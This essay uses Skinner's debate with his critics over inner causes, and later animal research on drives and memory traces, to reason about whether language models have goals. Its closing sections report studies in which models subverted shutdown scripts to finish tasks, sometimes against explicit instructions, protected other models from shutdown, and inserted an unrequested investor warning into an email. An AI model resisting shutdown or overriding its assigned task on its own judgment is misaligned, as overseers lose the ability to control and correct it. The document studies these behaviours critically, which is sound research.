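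A follower of Skinner could also add a direct law that lumps with all five properties usually catch fire in warm air. This law would predict the fire just as well without using a theoretical term. But a chemist who has never heated such a lump has no reason to believe the law except that the lump is probably phosphorus. The theoretical term is therefore useful before the direct law is available. The dispensability charge assumes that researchers already have the direct law or can easily get it.

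Hempel concluded that the dilemma rests on a false premise, because theories have purposes besides deducing some observations from others. He also wanted them to be economical and to suggest new research. His view that theoretical terms can help suggest research contradicts Skinner's charge that inner causes obstruct it, but Hempel did not compare research with and without theoretical terms, so neither man had much evidence on the point.

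He held that saying the drives in a theory of learning exist amounts to saying the theory is true, and he doubted that anyone could sort theoretical terms into those that refer to something and those that are merely auxiliary. His doubt counts against MacCorquodale and Meehl if they meant to divide terms this way. But the practical question of how much a speaker has claimed beyond the data remains.

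Hempel also showed how easy it is to construct a theory that entails a set of laws but is obviously worthless. For any laws about learning, the theory could consist of the axioms of some geometry and the stipulation that if the axioms hold, so do the laws. The claim that a model has a certain goal, and that a model with this goal would do exactly what this one did, is no better until it leads to something new.

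Lutz recounts in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel, in later lectures, called his general picture of scientific theories "misleading" and cited the 1958 essay as an example of his relying on it. The picture treated a theory as a set of formal axioms plus sentences linking them to observation. The chemist's inference doesn't depend on that picture, so Hempel's later criticism doesn't undermine the reply to Skinner.

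### Miller's nine laws and six

Neal Miller was an experimental psychologist who studied motivation in animals. The National Academy of Sciences' *Neal Miller* (2024) reprints a passage in which he describes his "especial aesthetic pleasure" in theories and experiments that fit together parsimoniously. In 1959 he pointed out that Skinner's chain from deprivation through thirst to drinking has only one cause, deprivation, and one effect, drinking. Including thirst as an inner variable is wasteful in that case, because it replaces one law linking deprivation to drinking with two.

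Miller considered three ways of making a rat thirsty: withholding water, feeding it dry food and injecting it with salt solution. He also considered three measures of thirst: how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine the water must contain before the rat stops drinking. Without an inner variable, a psychologist needs a separate law from each treatment to each measure, or nine laws in total. With thirst as an inner variable, the psychologist needs only six, three from the treatments to thirst and three from thirst to the measures. Both approaches need four laws when there are two treatments and two measures, but with ten of each, the psychologist needs 100 laws without the inner variable and 20 with it.

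The saving is real only if all three treatments produce the same thing. Suppose that thirst is a single number T, and that the rat makes 5T presses a minute, drinks 2T millilitres and tolerates T units of quinine. With invented values of T, the results would look like this:

| Treatment | Thirst (T) | Presses a minute | Water drunk (ml) | Quinine tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day without water | 6 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
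| A meal of dry food | 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| A salt injection | 6 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

The rats that went without water and the rats that received salt press equally fast. If pressing always rises with thirst, the two groups must have the same level of thirst, T, so they must also drink the same amount and tolerate the same amount of quinine. If the rats given salt drink twice as much, no single value of T can fit both groups, and at least one of the six laws is false. Nine separate laws would have fitted that result. The account with the inner variable therefore needs fewer laws and is easier to refute, and a psychologist who finds that the measures agree has learned something that the nine laws gave no reason to expect.

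Miller's own experiments gave mixed results on whether different measures of a drive agree. In 1957 he, Sampliner and Woodrow gave thirsty rats water either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Water by mouth reduced thirst more on both measures, drinking and bar pressing. But in 1950 Miller, Bailey and Stevenson had reported that rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, ate more than normal rats but worked less hard for food. A single hunger variable can't be both higher and lower than normal, so either hunger has several components or one of these measures is a poor guide to it.

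Even when the measures agree, Skinner could have used bar pressing in place of thirst. This would take five laws, three linking the treatments to pressing and two linking pressing to drinking and to the quinine measure. The substitution fails when something affects only pressing. A drug that weakens a rat's paws would slow its pressing without changing how much it drinks, and a psychologist who used pressing as the central variable would wrongly predict less drinking.

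Miller's reply is the most useful answer to the charge that inner causes are dispensable, because it specifies when an inner variable is worth having and what result would count against it. It doesn't establish what thirst is. An intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense would serve for all six laws, whether or not the rat feels thirsty.

### Skinner's standards applied to Skinner

Other critics asked whether Skinner's own explanations met his standards. In 1956 the philosopher Michael Scriven examined Skinner's definition of "theory", which covered any explanation that relied on events at another level of observation and described them in different terms. Scriven thought this definition did not separate the theories Skinner opposed from the explanations Skinner himself gave.

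Skinner's own explanations raise a problem for his objection to inner causes. When he explained a pigeon's pecking on Tuesday by its training on Monday, he appealed to events at another time and described them as deliveries of food, not as pecks. He could answer that the training and the pecking belong to the same level of observation because both are visible in the same apparatus. But that answer depends on what counts as a level. If a physiologist wires an electrode to the same recorder as the pecking key, it is hard to say why the electrical record belongs to a different level from the pecks.

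Scriven's criticism undermines any attempt to dismiss an explanation merely because it is "theoretical". Skinner's five charges don't depend on the definition, though.

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to give a functional analysis of speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Noam Chomsky granted that terms like "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have a reasonably clear meaning in animal experiments, but argued that they lose that meaning when Skinner applies them to conversation.

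Skinner gave the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", and he attributed the remark to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky asked how Skinner would explain it if the person had instead said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or had asked whether a companion remembered last summer's camping trip. Chomsky argued that Skinner could only reply that some other property of the painting was in control, and nobody can identify that property until the person has spoken. He saw the same defect in Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because of the reinforcement they get from it, and complained that "reinforced by" had come to mean little more than "likes" or "wants".

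This is the same charge of circularity, applied to a cause outside the body. The psychologist infers the stimulus from the remark and then uses the stimulus to explain the remark.

Skinner never wrote a reply to Chomsky. In a lecture quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, he said he had read half a dozen pages of Chomsky's typescript, "saw that it missed the point of my book, and went no further". The defence came in 1970 from MacCorquodale, who had helped draw the 1948 distinction. Skinner said he was glad of it, in another passage the Foundation reproduces. MacCorquodale read *Verbal Behavior* as a hypothesis: the principles Skinner had found in the laboratory also govern speech. On this reading, the remark about the painting illustrates how an explanation might go. An experimenter could look for the real controlling variables by changing the picture, the audience or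 the speaker's history. Since several variables act together, one painting can prompt many different remarks.

That is a fair defence of the research programme, but the individual explanations are still untested, even if someone could test them. Chomsky's objection applies to anyone who presents one as an established cause. It doesn't apply to the pigeon experiments, in which Skinner chose the coloured triangle before the bird pecked.

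It is easy to make the same mistake with language models. Someone who rejects a survival drive as the explanation may say instead that training must have rewarded something like the sabotage. Palisade's own suggestion about training is more plausible than a drive, but it is still a guess about the cause until somebody examines or varies the training.

### Explanations that presuppose intelligence

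Skinner gave so many reasons for rejecting mental explanations that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Brainstorms* (1978), suspected he had not found the right one. Skinner sometimes complained that mental causes are internal or inferred, but elsewhere he accepted internal events and made inferences himself. Dennett thought Skinner came closer when he complained that people can easily invent such causes. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a sleep-producing power. Dennett agreed that twentieth-century psychology was full of explanations like this, including the curiosity drives that were supposed to explain why rats in mazes were curious.

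But he denied that every mental explanation is of this kind. Suppose Tom is on the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes that Macy's is uptown. An affinity for uptown buses would be an empty explanation, but the want and the belief are informative because they also help predict what Tom will do in other situations. If he learns that the shop has moved downtown, for example, he should change buses.

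Even so, Dennett found an important truth in Skinner's story of the little man who watches a screen inside the brain. The explanation of Tom's journey assumes that Tom is rational enough to combine his want and his belief, so it can't also explain what makes him rational. A chess computer presents the same problem. If its designer explains a move by saying that the machine recognised that its opponent couldn't counterattack without losing a rook, we understand why it made that move, but we still don't know how anyone built a machine that recognises things.

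Dennett concluded that psychology's final explanations can't rely on terms like "belief store", but that Skinner was wrong to reject their use along the way. Researchers may use such a term as long as they specify what the store has to do and eventually describe a mechanism that does it. Geneticists, for example, made progress for years by treating a gene as whatever transmits a heritable trait. Dennett's argument answers most of Skinner's objection that inner causes only postpone explanation.

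Dennett also accused Skinner of confusing explaining with explaining away. The *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. This looks thoughtful, but if someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion she did so forty times. The mechanical explanation shows that the wasp is less intelligent than she seemed, because the mechanism is simple and rigid. If the explanation had described complicated inner machinery, she would still have looked clever. Skinner's explanations of pigeons' behaviour were also simple, and Dennett thought this had misled him into expecting every explanation of behaviour to make the animal or person seem less intelligent.

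Skinner had no such explanations for human behavior. Dennett described a man who hands over his wallet to a robber although he has never been robbed before. Skinner has to suppose that the man was once rewarded for responding to some similar threat, but he cannot specify the similarity. Dennett called this an external *virtus dormitiva*, and his complaint is essentially Chomsky's. Dennett added that many histories could have produced the response, and that all they have in common is that the man learned a certain piece of information. If so, Skinner's talk of histories depends on the notion of stored information that he hoped to avoid.

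One of his arguments against dispensability involves two chess computers that adjust their play as they learn. They play each other all night, and nobody records the games. In the morning Skinner has no history to work with, but an ordinary chess player can still predict many of their moves by asking which move would be best. Even a complete record of past moves wouldn't guarantee good predictions to someone who did not know each machine's starting state. When Skinner substituted h(D) for thirst, he assumed that outside conditions determine the inner state. In a system that learns, the inner state also depends on the system's earlier state.

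However, the chess player predicts the moves without looking inside either computer, so successful predictions are not evidence of any particular inner state. The predictions also depend on the computers playing well. A computer with an odd weakness would surprise a player who expected the best move, and the player could learn why only from its history or its program.

Dennett recognised that a mental description of a system can be true without a separate inner event that matches it. A programmer can truthfully say that a face-recognising machine is designed to ignore blemishes, even though no separate event of ignoring blemishes happens inside it. By the same reasoning, a language model could behave consistently enough to justify describing it as having a goal, even if no single direction in its activations corresponded to that goal.

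### What remains of the five charges

The argument that inner causes are dispensable fails as a general objection to them, but it can still succeed against particular claims. If an inner variable links only one cause to one effect, it adds nothing to the explanation. This is true of a survival drive inferred from a single kind of sabotage in a single kind of test. To answer the objection, a researcher would have to find several circumstances that strengthen the supposed drive and several kinds of behaviour that change with it.

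Skinner's charge of circularity still stands in full, and Chomsky and Dennett extended it to explanations by training history. Sceptics about hidden goals must therefore meet the same burden as the people they criticise. Skinner's charge that inner causes only defer explanation now amounts to a demand for further work. A researcher may say "the model has a goal" before knowing the mechanism, provided that the statement specifies what the mechanism must do and someone then looks for it.

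Skinner's critics did the least to address the problem of surplus meaning. MacCorquodale and Meehl described it without solving it. Hempel's example of phosphorus and Miller's example of thirst don't address it, because neither depends on whether the name is apt. Dennett remarked that programmers can label the states of a program as casually as they like, because they base their predictions on the program's specification. Interpretability researchers who call a feature a "toxic persona" have no such specification, so they have to base their predictions on what they have measured.

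Skinner's charge that appeals to inner causes obstruct research is a claim about how researchers behave, and nobody in this exchange collected data on it. The history of genetics shows at least that a science can posit an unobserved cause and keep looking for it. Psychologists had similarly posited drives and memory traces, expecting that later research would find them, and they could test this once they could examine and alter the brain.

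## What became of drives and memory traces in animal research

In the 1940s Skinner trained twenty pigeons to peck at a complex picture projected onto a translucent key. A bird got food only if it pecked fast and steadily and hit one particular feature of the picture. He then moved the birds to ordinary living quarters and tested small groups after six months, one year, two years and four years. Skinner reported in his 1950 essay that the mere passage of time had "surprisingly little effect".

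For the four-year test, Skinner reduced each bird to about 80 per cent of its free-feeding weight. The birds did not peck when the key was in place but unlit. When he projected the picture, all four responded quickly. The bird that responded most, whose record he printed, struck the key within two seconds, at the exact spot where pecking had once brought food. It pecked about 700 times in the next hour. Skinner estimated that this was between a quarter and a half as many pecks as the bird would have made without the delay.

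Something must have preserved the effect of the training over those four years. Many psychologists would have called it a memory trace, or engram, meaning a lasting physical change that learning leaves in the brain. They would have added a hunger drive, since Skinner had to make the birds hungry again before testing them. Skinner left it to future physiologists to explain what happened inside the birds, and predicted that psychologists who proposed inner states to explain it would stop looking for the conditions that control behaviour. More than seventy years of research now bear on that prediction.

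### Hull's all-purpose drive

Clark Hull set out the most complete theory of drive in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). He was as wary of human-sounding explanations as Skinner was. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, quotes his advice to regard an animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot". In Hull's theory, an animal's tendency to make a response (E) depends on its drive (D) and on the strength of the habit (H). In the simplest form:

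E = D × H

Each habit links one stimulus to one response, and it grows stronger when the response is followed by a reduction in drive. Drive is a single quantity to which hunger, thirst and all other needs contribute. It energizes behavior without directing it, because it multiplies the strength of every habit by the same amount. If a rat has a habit of strength 0.6 for pressing a lever and one of strength 0.2 for pulling a chain, an increase in drive from 10 to 20 raises its tendency to press from 6 to 12 and its tendency to pull from 2 to 4, whichever need caused the increase.

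Hunger and thirst each bring out the kinds of behaviour that suit them, rather than energising activity in general, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning. A need strengthens a learned action only after the animal has had a chance to find out what the reward is worth to it when it has that need.

Experiments also went against Hull's account of reward. If a rat finds food rewarding because food reduces hunger, then food delivered straight to the stomach should be rewarding too. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes studies in which rats would not press a bar to feed themselves through a stomach tube, but learned to press when each infusion came with a taste of saccharin. In other studies, rats worked for stomach feeding but earned only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. Dogs that received a full day's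 calories by vein kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese.

In the 1960s researchers found that rats would work eagerly to stimulate certain sites in the hypothalamus through electrodes. When the experimenters gave the same stimulation without requiring work, the rats started to eat, drink or mate. This conflicted with drive theory, which implied that anything that increased hunger would be unpleasant.

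According to Berridge, drive and drive reduction dominated much of the thinking about motivation from 1900 to the 1970s, so Skinner could fairly say that the idea set psychology back decades. But the theory also gave researchers a reason to do some of the experiments that refuted it. For example, they would not have thought to bypass a dog's mouth to study reward unless they suspected that the mouth didn't matter.

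When drive theory lost support, most researchers adopted a different inner cause, incentive motivation, rather than giving up inner causes altogether, as Skinner had hoped they would. In this account, hunger makes food and the signs of food more attractive instead of directly pushing the animal to act. This fits an otherwise puzzling result. Rats generally do not eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue that used to accompany eating can make them eat even when they are full.

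The newer theory also passed a harder test. Rats learned that a squirt of extremely salty water followed whenever a lever slid out of the wall, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again, even though all their experience with the lever had taught them to avoid it. Skinner could have added salt deficiency to his list of outside conditions, but he would have had no earlier records from which to predict its effect on these rats.

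### Neurons that make a fed mouse eat

In 2011 Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson reported that they could make mice eat by switching on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, after the agouti-related peptide they release. They used optogenetics, giving the neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel so that light delivered into the brain would make them fire. *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain* records that the mice ate more when more of the neurons had taken up the channel, regardless of how those neurons were distributed. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* confirms that activating these cells causes intense feeding even in mice with unlimited access to food. If researchers destroy the cells in adult mice, the mice starve to death within a few days, according to *AgRP neurons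 trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*.

The charge of circularity does not apply here, because researchers can detect the activity in a mouse that has no food to eat and can produce it in a well-fed mouse. Skinner's argument that deprivation alone would predict the behaviour also fails, because well-fed mice ate when researchers produced the activity. Researchers attempt something similar when they steer a language model.

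Recordings from live mice, however, showed that the neurons did not behave as a drive should. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* sets out the older view, in which fasting changes the levels of hormones such as leptin and ghrelin, the hormones activate the neurons, and the resulting "hunger drive" lasts until the animal has eaten enough to restore those levels. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* explains that the neurons do become more active during a fast, but fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and stay quiet for the rest of the meal.

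One possible explanation was that the neurons' effect outlasts their activity. To test this, researchers stimulated the neurons in fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after an overnight fast, even on the first trial, before they could have learned anything about the procedure. Researchers later traced the lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, another substance the neurons release.

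Researchers still disagree about whether the activity is unpleasant. In one experiment, mice learned to avoid a flavour they had tasted during stimulation, which suggests the aversive drive of the old theories. In another, mice worked to turn the same neurons on. Berridge thinks the unpleasantness may come partly from extreme or unnatural stimulation, and he expects later experiments to separate it from the appetite. He favours incentive theories, so his forecast comes from one side of the dispute.

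Equating the hunger drive with AgRP neurons would also be too simple. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that mice survive the destruction of these cells at birth with little change in how they feed. Mice that have never been able to make agouti-related peptide or neuropeptide Y also eat normally. A developing brain can evidently regulate eating in some other way, so a mouse without these cells may still get hungry.

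### Learning that does not show in behaviour

While Hull was working on drive, Edward Tolman was studying what rats learn in mazes. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik gave rats one run a day. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and a third group found food only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that the third group had caught up with the first by day 12. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout in the first ten days but had no reason to use that knowledge until there was food. This latent learning matters here because the supposed inner state was present before the behaviour that revealed it.

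The experiment is less decisive than its reputation suggests. Ormrod (2008) notes that the rats that never found food also improved somewhat, so something other than food, such as release from the maze, may have rewarded them. The rats may also have lost interest in blind alleys they had already explored. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks and concluded that they overstate the findings. He argues that the experiments did not prove that reward is unnecessary for learning, or that only a map in the rat's head could explain the results. He also corrects textbooks that count Skinner among those refuted, since Skinner never held that all learning requires reinforcement.

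Tolman proposed such a "cognitive map" in 1948. By then his laboratory had built a plus-shaped maze to test his view against Hull's. Rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. One group always found food in the same arm, so it had to learn a place. The other always found food after the same turn, so it had to learn a response. The first group learned much faster, which seemed to favour Tolman. Then Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats in plainer surroundings with a single landmark, a reflective disc, and afterwards moved the disc to the other side of the room. Most of the rats still made their usual turn.

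Psychologists argued over such results for about a decade. In 1957 Frank Restle reviewed them and concluded that a rat uses whatever cues are available, that it is not by nature a place learner or a response learner, and that further "definitive" studies would be "fruitless". For instance, rats tend to learn places when there are many landmarks around them, and turns when they are trained for a long time. This episode supports Skinner's charge better than anything else in the record, because two camps spent years trying to show which inner process was the real one when their results depended on the conditions each laboratory had happened to choose.

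Goodman describes how neuroscientists took up the mazes again decades later and found that the two kinds of learning rely mainly on different parts of the brain, place learning on the hippocampus and response learning on part of the striatum. In 1996 Packard and McGaugh trained rats until they had switched from going to a particular place to making a particular turn. When the experimenters then numbed part of the striatum, the rats went back to the place, which showed that they had kept the earlier learning even though their recent behaviour had given no sign of it.

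Researchers had meanwhile found a possible mechanism for Tolman's map. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular spot. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later argued that these "place cells" are part of a cognitive map of the kind Tolman had proposed. Hull's school was unlikely to make this discovery. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that its members preferred extremely simple set-ups, such as the T-maze, and assumed they would come to understand complex behaviour later.

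Place cells don't confirm everything the word "map" suggests. Someone with a map can take a shortcut, and in 1946 Tolman and two colleagues reported that rats could do this when their usual path was blocked. Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to reproduce the result. Scientists have still credited other animals with cognitive maps, including honeybees, frogs and sea turtles (Dhein, 2023).

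### Setting off a memory with light

Evidence for the memory trace took longer to find. Richard Semon coined the word "engram" for it in 1904. Karl Lashley then spent decades removing pieces of rats' brains in search of one, and reported in 1950, the year of Skinner's essay, that he had not found it. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* attributes the delay to a lack of tools for labeling the particular cells that had been active while an animal learned something.

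Liu and colleagues solved this problem in 2012. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains the method. Neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos* when they have been highly active. The team used mice in which this gene also triggered production of a light-sensitive channel, but only when the mice were not receiving the drug doxycycline. They withdrew the drug and gave the mice electric shocks in a box, which tagged the cells that were active at the time in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Later the team put the mice in a different box, where nothing bad had happened, and shone blue light on the tagged cells. The mice froze, which is a sign of fear.

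Experiments with young mice come close to Skinner's retention test. Mice, like people, forget most of what happens to them in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged cells while mice received shocks at 17 days old, then tested the mice as adults at 63 days. The mice showed only background levels of freezing with the light off, but froze much more when light activated the tagged cells. Other mice went through the same procedure without shocks and had just as many tagged cells, but light did not make them freeze. So the effect depended on what the mice had learned, and a trace of that learning had lasted 46 days without showing in their behaviour.

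Researchers can also create a memory of something that never happened. In *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) review work in which they tagged the cells that were active while mice were in a harmless box, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice froze when they were returned to the harmless box, although nothing that had happened to them there would have led anyone to predict this. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* includes the opposite kind of experiment, in which researchers silenced tagged cells while mice were remembering a shock, and the mice showed less fear.

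These results don't show that the tagged cells contain the memory. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* suggests that they may represent only the box, and that activating them may activate other cells in the amygdala that store the link between the box and the shock. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* found that the cells for one memory lie in many regions, which may help explain why Lashley couldn't cut a memory out. Skinner was right to warn physiologists against looking for stored copies of experience.

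### Productive posits and idle ones

Skinner's charge that belief in inner causes obstructs research is false as a general rule about science. Researchers who believed in hunger and memory traces kept looking for what produced them, and eventually learned to switch some of them on. It is much harder to say whether they would have succeeded sooner by following Skinner's approach. *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) calls concepts of motivation "vital to progress", but there was no second science of behaviour that did without them, so the claim can't be tested by comparison.

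The inner states that proved useful had consequences beyond the behaviour that first suggested them. If a lasting memory trace exists, for example, it should be possible to trigger it in a different box from the one where the animal was trained. An "aggression drive" inferred from aggression, an example from Schultheiss and Wirth (2018), has no such consequences. Skinner himself had proposed an inner state that also had none, a "reserve" of responses that training fills and extinction drains. By 1950 he had decided that it added little to the observed curves. One of his pigeons had almost stopped pecking, then pecked more than 500 more times in a burst some forty-five minutes into extinction, which is hard to explain if its reserve was nearly empty.

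Testable consequences were not enough by themselves. Hull's theory had plenty, and it lasted for decades after 1943 partly because its supporters could treat awkward results as puzzles rather than as evidence against it. Semon's engram was a good idea, but for a century researchers could not make much use of it. The tools that changed this came largely from molecular biology, so the psychologists who had kept the idea alive can't take all the credit. The later experiments also relied on the kind of knowledge Skinner wanted psychologists to collect. Liu's team could recognise a reactivated memory only because earlier researchers had established what a mouse does after a shock and in which surroundings it does so.

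Even successful searches often found something different from what researchers had named. In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, thought the brain chemical dopamine caused pleasure, because animals deprived of its effects stopped seeking rewards. Berridge's team measured pleasure separately, by how a rat licks its lips at a sweet taste. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer tried to eat, but they licked their lips as much as ever. If the team had measured only how hard the rats worked for food, the result would have looked like a loss of pleasure.

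## Changing the conditions before inferring a drive

Skinner objected that researchers who name an inner cause stop looking for the conditions that control the behaviour. Anyone who suspects that a model has a survival drive can answer this objection by looking for those conditions first. The psychologists who argued over whether rats learn places or turns might have ended their dispute years sooner if they had swapped mazes.

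Language models suit this kind of experiment better than rats, which remember earlier mazes. A researcher can run a model through the same scene a thousand times, change one sentence, and run it another thousand times, with nothing carried over between runs.

The result also determines which remedy will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to make a program run faster, a filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape the monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter.

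### Chimpanzees and scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Herbert Terrace, who taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, later concluded from video recordings that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers.

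Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in work on scheming, where researchers often presented a striking transcript instead of a properly controlled experiment. They also objected to mentalistic language. Saying that a model "schemes" implies that it knows what its developers want, works against them and hides that it is doing so. A record of one bad action doesn't establish any of this. Skinner would have described the knowledge, opposition and concealment as additional properties suggested by the term.

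Changing the vocabulary would not be enough. Terrace changed his mind because of what he saw the teachers doing, and he would have learned nothing by calling the signs "hand movements". Similarly, a researcher who writes "edits to the shutdown script" instead of "self-preservation" still has to find out what produces the edits.

### The order of the experiments

*Model Incrimination* proposes a simple method with two stages. Investigators first read what the model wrote while it was working, to collect possible explanations, and then change the scenario to test them. Since nobody knows the true motive, the investigators rely on several independent experiments pointing the same way. In more detail, the work goes roughly like this:

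1. List the motives and mistakes that could each have produced the behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text known as the chain of thought. It may not give the real cause of the action, but it often contains possibilities that the investigator would not have thought of.
2. Remove one condition at a time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
3. Remove several conditions together, in case any one of them is enough to keep the behaviour going.
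4. Vary the stakes. A model that acts to preserve itself should resist permanent deletion at least as much as a temporary shutdown.
5. Run a control without the conflict, so that the model can do what the drive supposedly opposes without giving up anything else.

A change in conditions tests for a drive only if the drive and some rival explanation predict different results. Any behaviour will stop if an experimenter changes the conditions enough. A thirsty rat stops pressing a lever when someone takes the lever away, but this is not evidence against thirst.

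### Shutdown resistance

Palisade expanded its shutdown experiments considerably after the first reports in 2025. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials.

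The models differed greatly from one another, and their behaviour depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. They obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Neither a survival drive nor a simple explanation based on confusing instructions would lead us to expect that difference.

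Google DeepMind built a version of the scenario for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model receives maths problems one at a time by running a command, and must submit all its answers at the end. When it requests the third problem, a warning appears that the next request will shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting any answers.

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made the request immediately. By this strict measure, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. The other 93 per cent were not all sabotage, since the model often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script. The team then changed the conditions:

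| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning of a possible shutdown, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Explicit statement that the shutdown instruction comes before all others | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

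In the second condition, the remaining 16 per cent of runs included attempts to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run. In all of these runs, the team found references in the model's reasoning to finishing the main task or saving its progress, so it next specified which instruction mattered more.

The fourth condition is the most informative because the two explanations lead to different predictions. If Gemini had a strong drive to survive, the threat of being wiped should have brought back some resistance, whereas the threat should not have mattered if Gemini was merely unsure which instruction to follow. The threat made no difference. The final condition supports the same conclusion, since Gemini did not resist shutdown once shutdown no longer interfered with the task, even though the instructions were just as unclear as before.

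The team also tried its clarified instructions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and saw no resistance in 500 runs. But seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs doesn't prove that a model never resists. If the true rate of resistance were three in a thousand, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in twenty.

Palisade had also tried clarifying its instructions, but some resistance remained. Its wording also worked less well than the Google DeepMind team's own when the team tried both in its scenario. The team concluded that both sets of results were compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation, which the scenario was too noisy to measure. That seems right for the three models the team tested. But the conclusion doesn't account for every model in Palisade's much larger set, and a model that interferes 97 per cent of the time after being told not to needs its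 own investigation.

### Obedience and reasoning about means

A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post thought the team had tested for the wrong thing. The reader was worried about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will find some of the same steps useful. Avoiding shutdown is a standard example, since a system that is switched off can't complete its task. On this view, Gemini may well have reasoned that preventing the shutdown would help, but given more weight to a clear order. Developers can add an order against each bad action they think of, but they will not think of them all.

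One of the post's authors replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, a model has a task, notices that a shutdown would interrupt it, and acts to prevent the shutdown. In the general kind, training has made the model try to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The author thought that narrow reasoning and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results, and no longer regarded the experiment as evidence of the general kind. The reader answered that narrow reasoning was the worry, because a more capable model would apply it to more tasks and situations.

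The two sides hardly disagree about what controls the behaviour. Both think Gemini resists when a shutdown would interrupt its task and it has no clear instruction to allow it. They disagree mostly about the future, and rerunning the same scenario can't settle that. The reader is right that obedience doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, and Gemini's reasoning about finishing its task is fairly good evidence that some took place. But such reasoning isn't a drive in the sense of a state that pushes toward survival across many situations. If it were, Gemini should also have resisted shutdown after the maths was finished.

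Google DeepMind's explanation only works if the shutdown interrupts a task. In 2026 researchers reported "peer preservation", in which models act to protect other models from shutdown, without using prompts that emphasised a goal, so an unfinished task is a less convincing explanation for this behaviour. The name "peer preservation" is still an interpretation. A model might interfere because it treats the loss of any working system as damage, or because the scene resembles a story about loyal machines. An experimenter could test the first possibility by threatening a database instead of a model, and the second by making the other model a stranger with no part in the story.

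### Why one model warned the investors

The clearest example of removing conditions concerns a behaviour many people would approve of. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the product to track ethnic minorities. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs.

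The researchers first replaced the disturbing parts of the review with routine content, and the warnings stopped completely. So the model was reacting to the surveillance and not to another feature of the set-up. They then read its reasoning and found several candidate motives, including moral concern, fear of breaking the law and a wish to protect the investors or the company. The model often mentioned that it was working unsupervised. The researchers treated this as an enabling condition, which might lead the model to act on a concern but would not create one.

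Each of these possibilities suggested a change to the scenario:

| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention of an unsupervised workflow | 51% |
| The review states that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
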